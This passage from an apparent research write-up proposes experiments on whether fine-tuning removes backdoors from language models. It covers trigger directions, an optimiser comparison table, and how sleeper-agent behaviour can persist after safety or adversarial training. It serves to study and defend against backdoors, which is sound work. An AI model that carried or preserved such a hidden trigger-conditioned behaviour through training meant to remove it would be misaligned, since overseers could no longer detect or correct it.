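So in most of these models the backdoor depends on a single direction, and removing it hardly affects accuracy on clean images. The direction may still have a high second moment, because clean activations could have a sizeable component along it that later layers ignore. It would then look well covered in $C$. Karayalçin and colleagues did not measure this second moment, and they didn't fine-tune the models afterwards.

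The direction also depends on the layer and token position. At the special token from which the classifier reads its answer, steering usually had little effect in early layers, then became effective over two or three layers, which differed by type of attack. In a language model, the trigger's signal also has to travel from the trigger's own tokens to later positions, so an experimenter should find $u$ at the layer and positions where changing the activations along it changes the answer.

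Some triggers, such as a topic or a style, can't simply be deleted from a prompt to produce a matching clean one. When pairs are unavailable, *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), a defence for image classifiers, takes the difference between the average triggered activation and the average clean one. That estimate also includes any other difference between the two sets, so they need to be matched more carefully.

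### An experiment that could separate the explanations

After testing a direction, an experimenter can vary the energy along it and measure how the hidden response changes. The starting models should include several seeds and several ways of inserting the backdoor. Removal runs should update all the weights, because LoRA's random first factor changes responses along directions absent from the data.

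One realistic way to add energy along $u$ is to mix in text that partly activates it, such as misspelled or incomplete versions of the trigger string, paired with normal answers. However, this text also brings in other features. A cleaner method leaves the text unchanged and adds a multiple of $u$ to the layer's input on randomly chosen tokens during training. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the trigger has a component of 8 along $u$ and ordinary tokens have a second moment of 1 from interference. Adding a component of 6 on 0.1%, 0.4% or 1.6% of tokens then contributes 0.036, 0.144 or 0.576 to the second moment. The three conditions differ only in how often the component is added. The added component must be large enough to bring out some of the hidden response, because otherwise the model makes no error that training could correct.

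If the rarest condition removes 5% of the hidden response, the earlier formulas give rough estimates of how much the other two remove. These estimates assume that only the added tokens remove the response and that it fades at a single rate.

| Optimiser in the removal run | 0.1% of tokens | 0.4% of tokens | 1.6% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, or Adam with shared weights | 5% | 19% | 56% |
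| SOAP with noisy gradients | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Muon | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If training instead corrected the interference on ordinary tokens as readily as the added component, the amount removed would depend on the total second moment, which rises only from 1.04 to 1.58. Gradient descent would then remove 5%, 5.5% and 7.5% in the three runs. The same runs can therefore also test whether interference erodes a hidden behaviour.

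A control condition should keep the second moment the same but start with an error signal near zero. To do this, the experimenter can use the starting model's own output probabilities, including any trace of the hidden behaviour, as the target on the tokens with the added component. If the response fades as much in this condition as with normal answers, correcting the behaviour does not explain the fading.

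All these comparisons need runs that match in loss and in total weight change. Weight change has to match because a run that moved the weights further would change the response to every direction, including $u$. The loss should be measured on a common set of ordinary text, because the added tokens affect the training loss. An experimenter can usually find checkpoints that agree fairly well on both quantities by adjusting the learning rate and the number of steps. Plain gradient descent may never reach the loss of the other optimisers on a language model, in which case it can be used only in the comparison at equal weight change. Three frequencies, two kinds of target, four optimisers and five seeds make 120 runs. At 10 million tokens each, about the size of the removal runs in the 15-backdoor experiments, they would use 1.2 billion tokens.

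At each checkpoint, the experimenter would record what fraction of the original response training had removed, using projection as before, and how often the hidden behaviour appeared on triggered prompts. Each run should end with further training on ordinary answers, written in a different style and without the trigger, to see whether the behaviour returns.

### How to read the results

The prediction would gain support if the share removed rose with frequency roughly as in the table, the behaviour faded as that share rose, and the control condition stayed flat. A steep rise with frequency under gradient descent but a flat result under Muon would also support the account of optimisers.

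If the behaviour instead disappeared at every frequency while the share removed stayed near zero, the argument would be right about the layer but would not predict what the model does. The pirate results make this outcome quite likely, at least when the new answers differ a lot from the old ones. It would be confirmed if the behaviour returned after the final round of training.

If training with gradient descent removed the same large share of the response at every frequency, that would be stronger evidence against the argument. Either related features would be causing the removal, or the layer's inputs would have changed so much that the original $u$ no longer described the trigger. Comparing $u$ with sign-flipped directions of the same second moment and finding $u$ again at each checkpoint would both help to separate these cases. If the response faded with frequency but the behaviour didn't,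 that would suggest the trigger has another route through the network.

Partial triggers can give a false negative. Training on them may only teach the model to distinguish them from the complete trigger, as adversarial training sometimes did in *Sleeper Agents*. The model then responds less to the partial triggers, but the complete one still produces the hidden behaviour. Adding the component along $u$ directly avoids this problem if $u$ covers the whole trigger. If the model recognises the trigger from several separate directions, the experimenter has to vary all of them.

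A fragile backdoor is more likely to give a false positive. Ordinary safety training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little damage to the models. An experiment on such a model would show the backdoor being removed whatever the energy, so every starting model also needs a run on data with no added component. The method of inserting the backdoor may contribute to its fragility. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow task leaves readable traces in a model's activations. If a backdoor leaves such traces on ordinary text, training on ordinary data may produce error signals that gradually weaken it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) find that the way researchers train in a behaviour strongly affects how easily interpretability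 methods can read it. They don't test persistence, but their finding is a good reason to include models that learned their hidden behaviour during general post-training rather than in a separate final step.

Some apparent effects along $u$ will also come from the base model rather than the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports this problem in recovering unknown triggers from weight changes. Its raw score for each candidate correlated at 0.78 between two unrelated clean models. In a test with three triggers, the raw score found none, but the score standardised against clean fine-tuned models found all three. The method also had to probe each layer in that layer's own coordinates, because the trigger token's embedding matched exactly at the first layer but less well at deeper layers. A removal experiment should therefore measure $u$ separately at every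 layer, after normalisation, and repeat the removal runs on a model that never had the backdoor, to show how far the same data move that model's weights along $u$.
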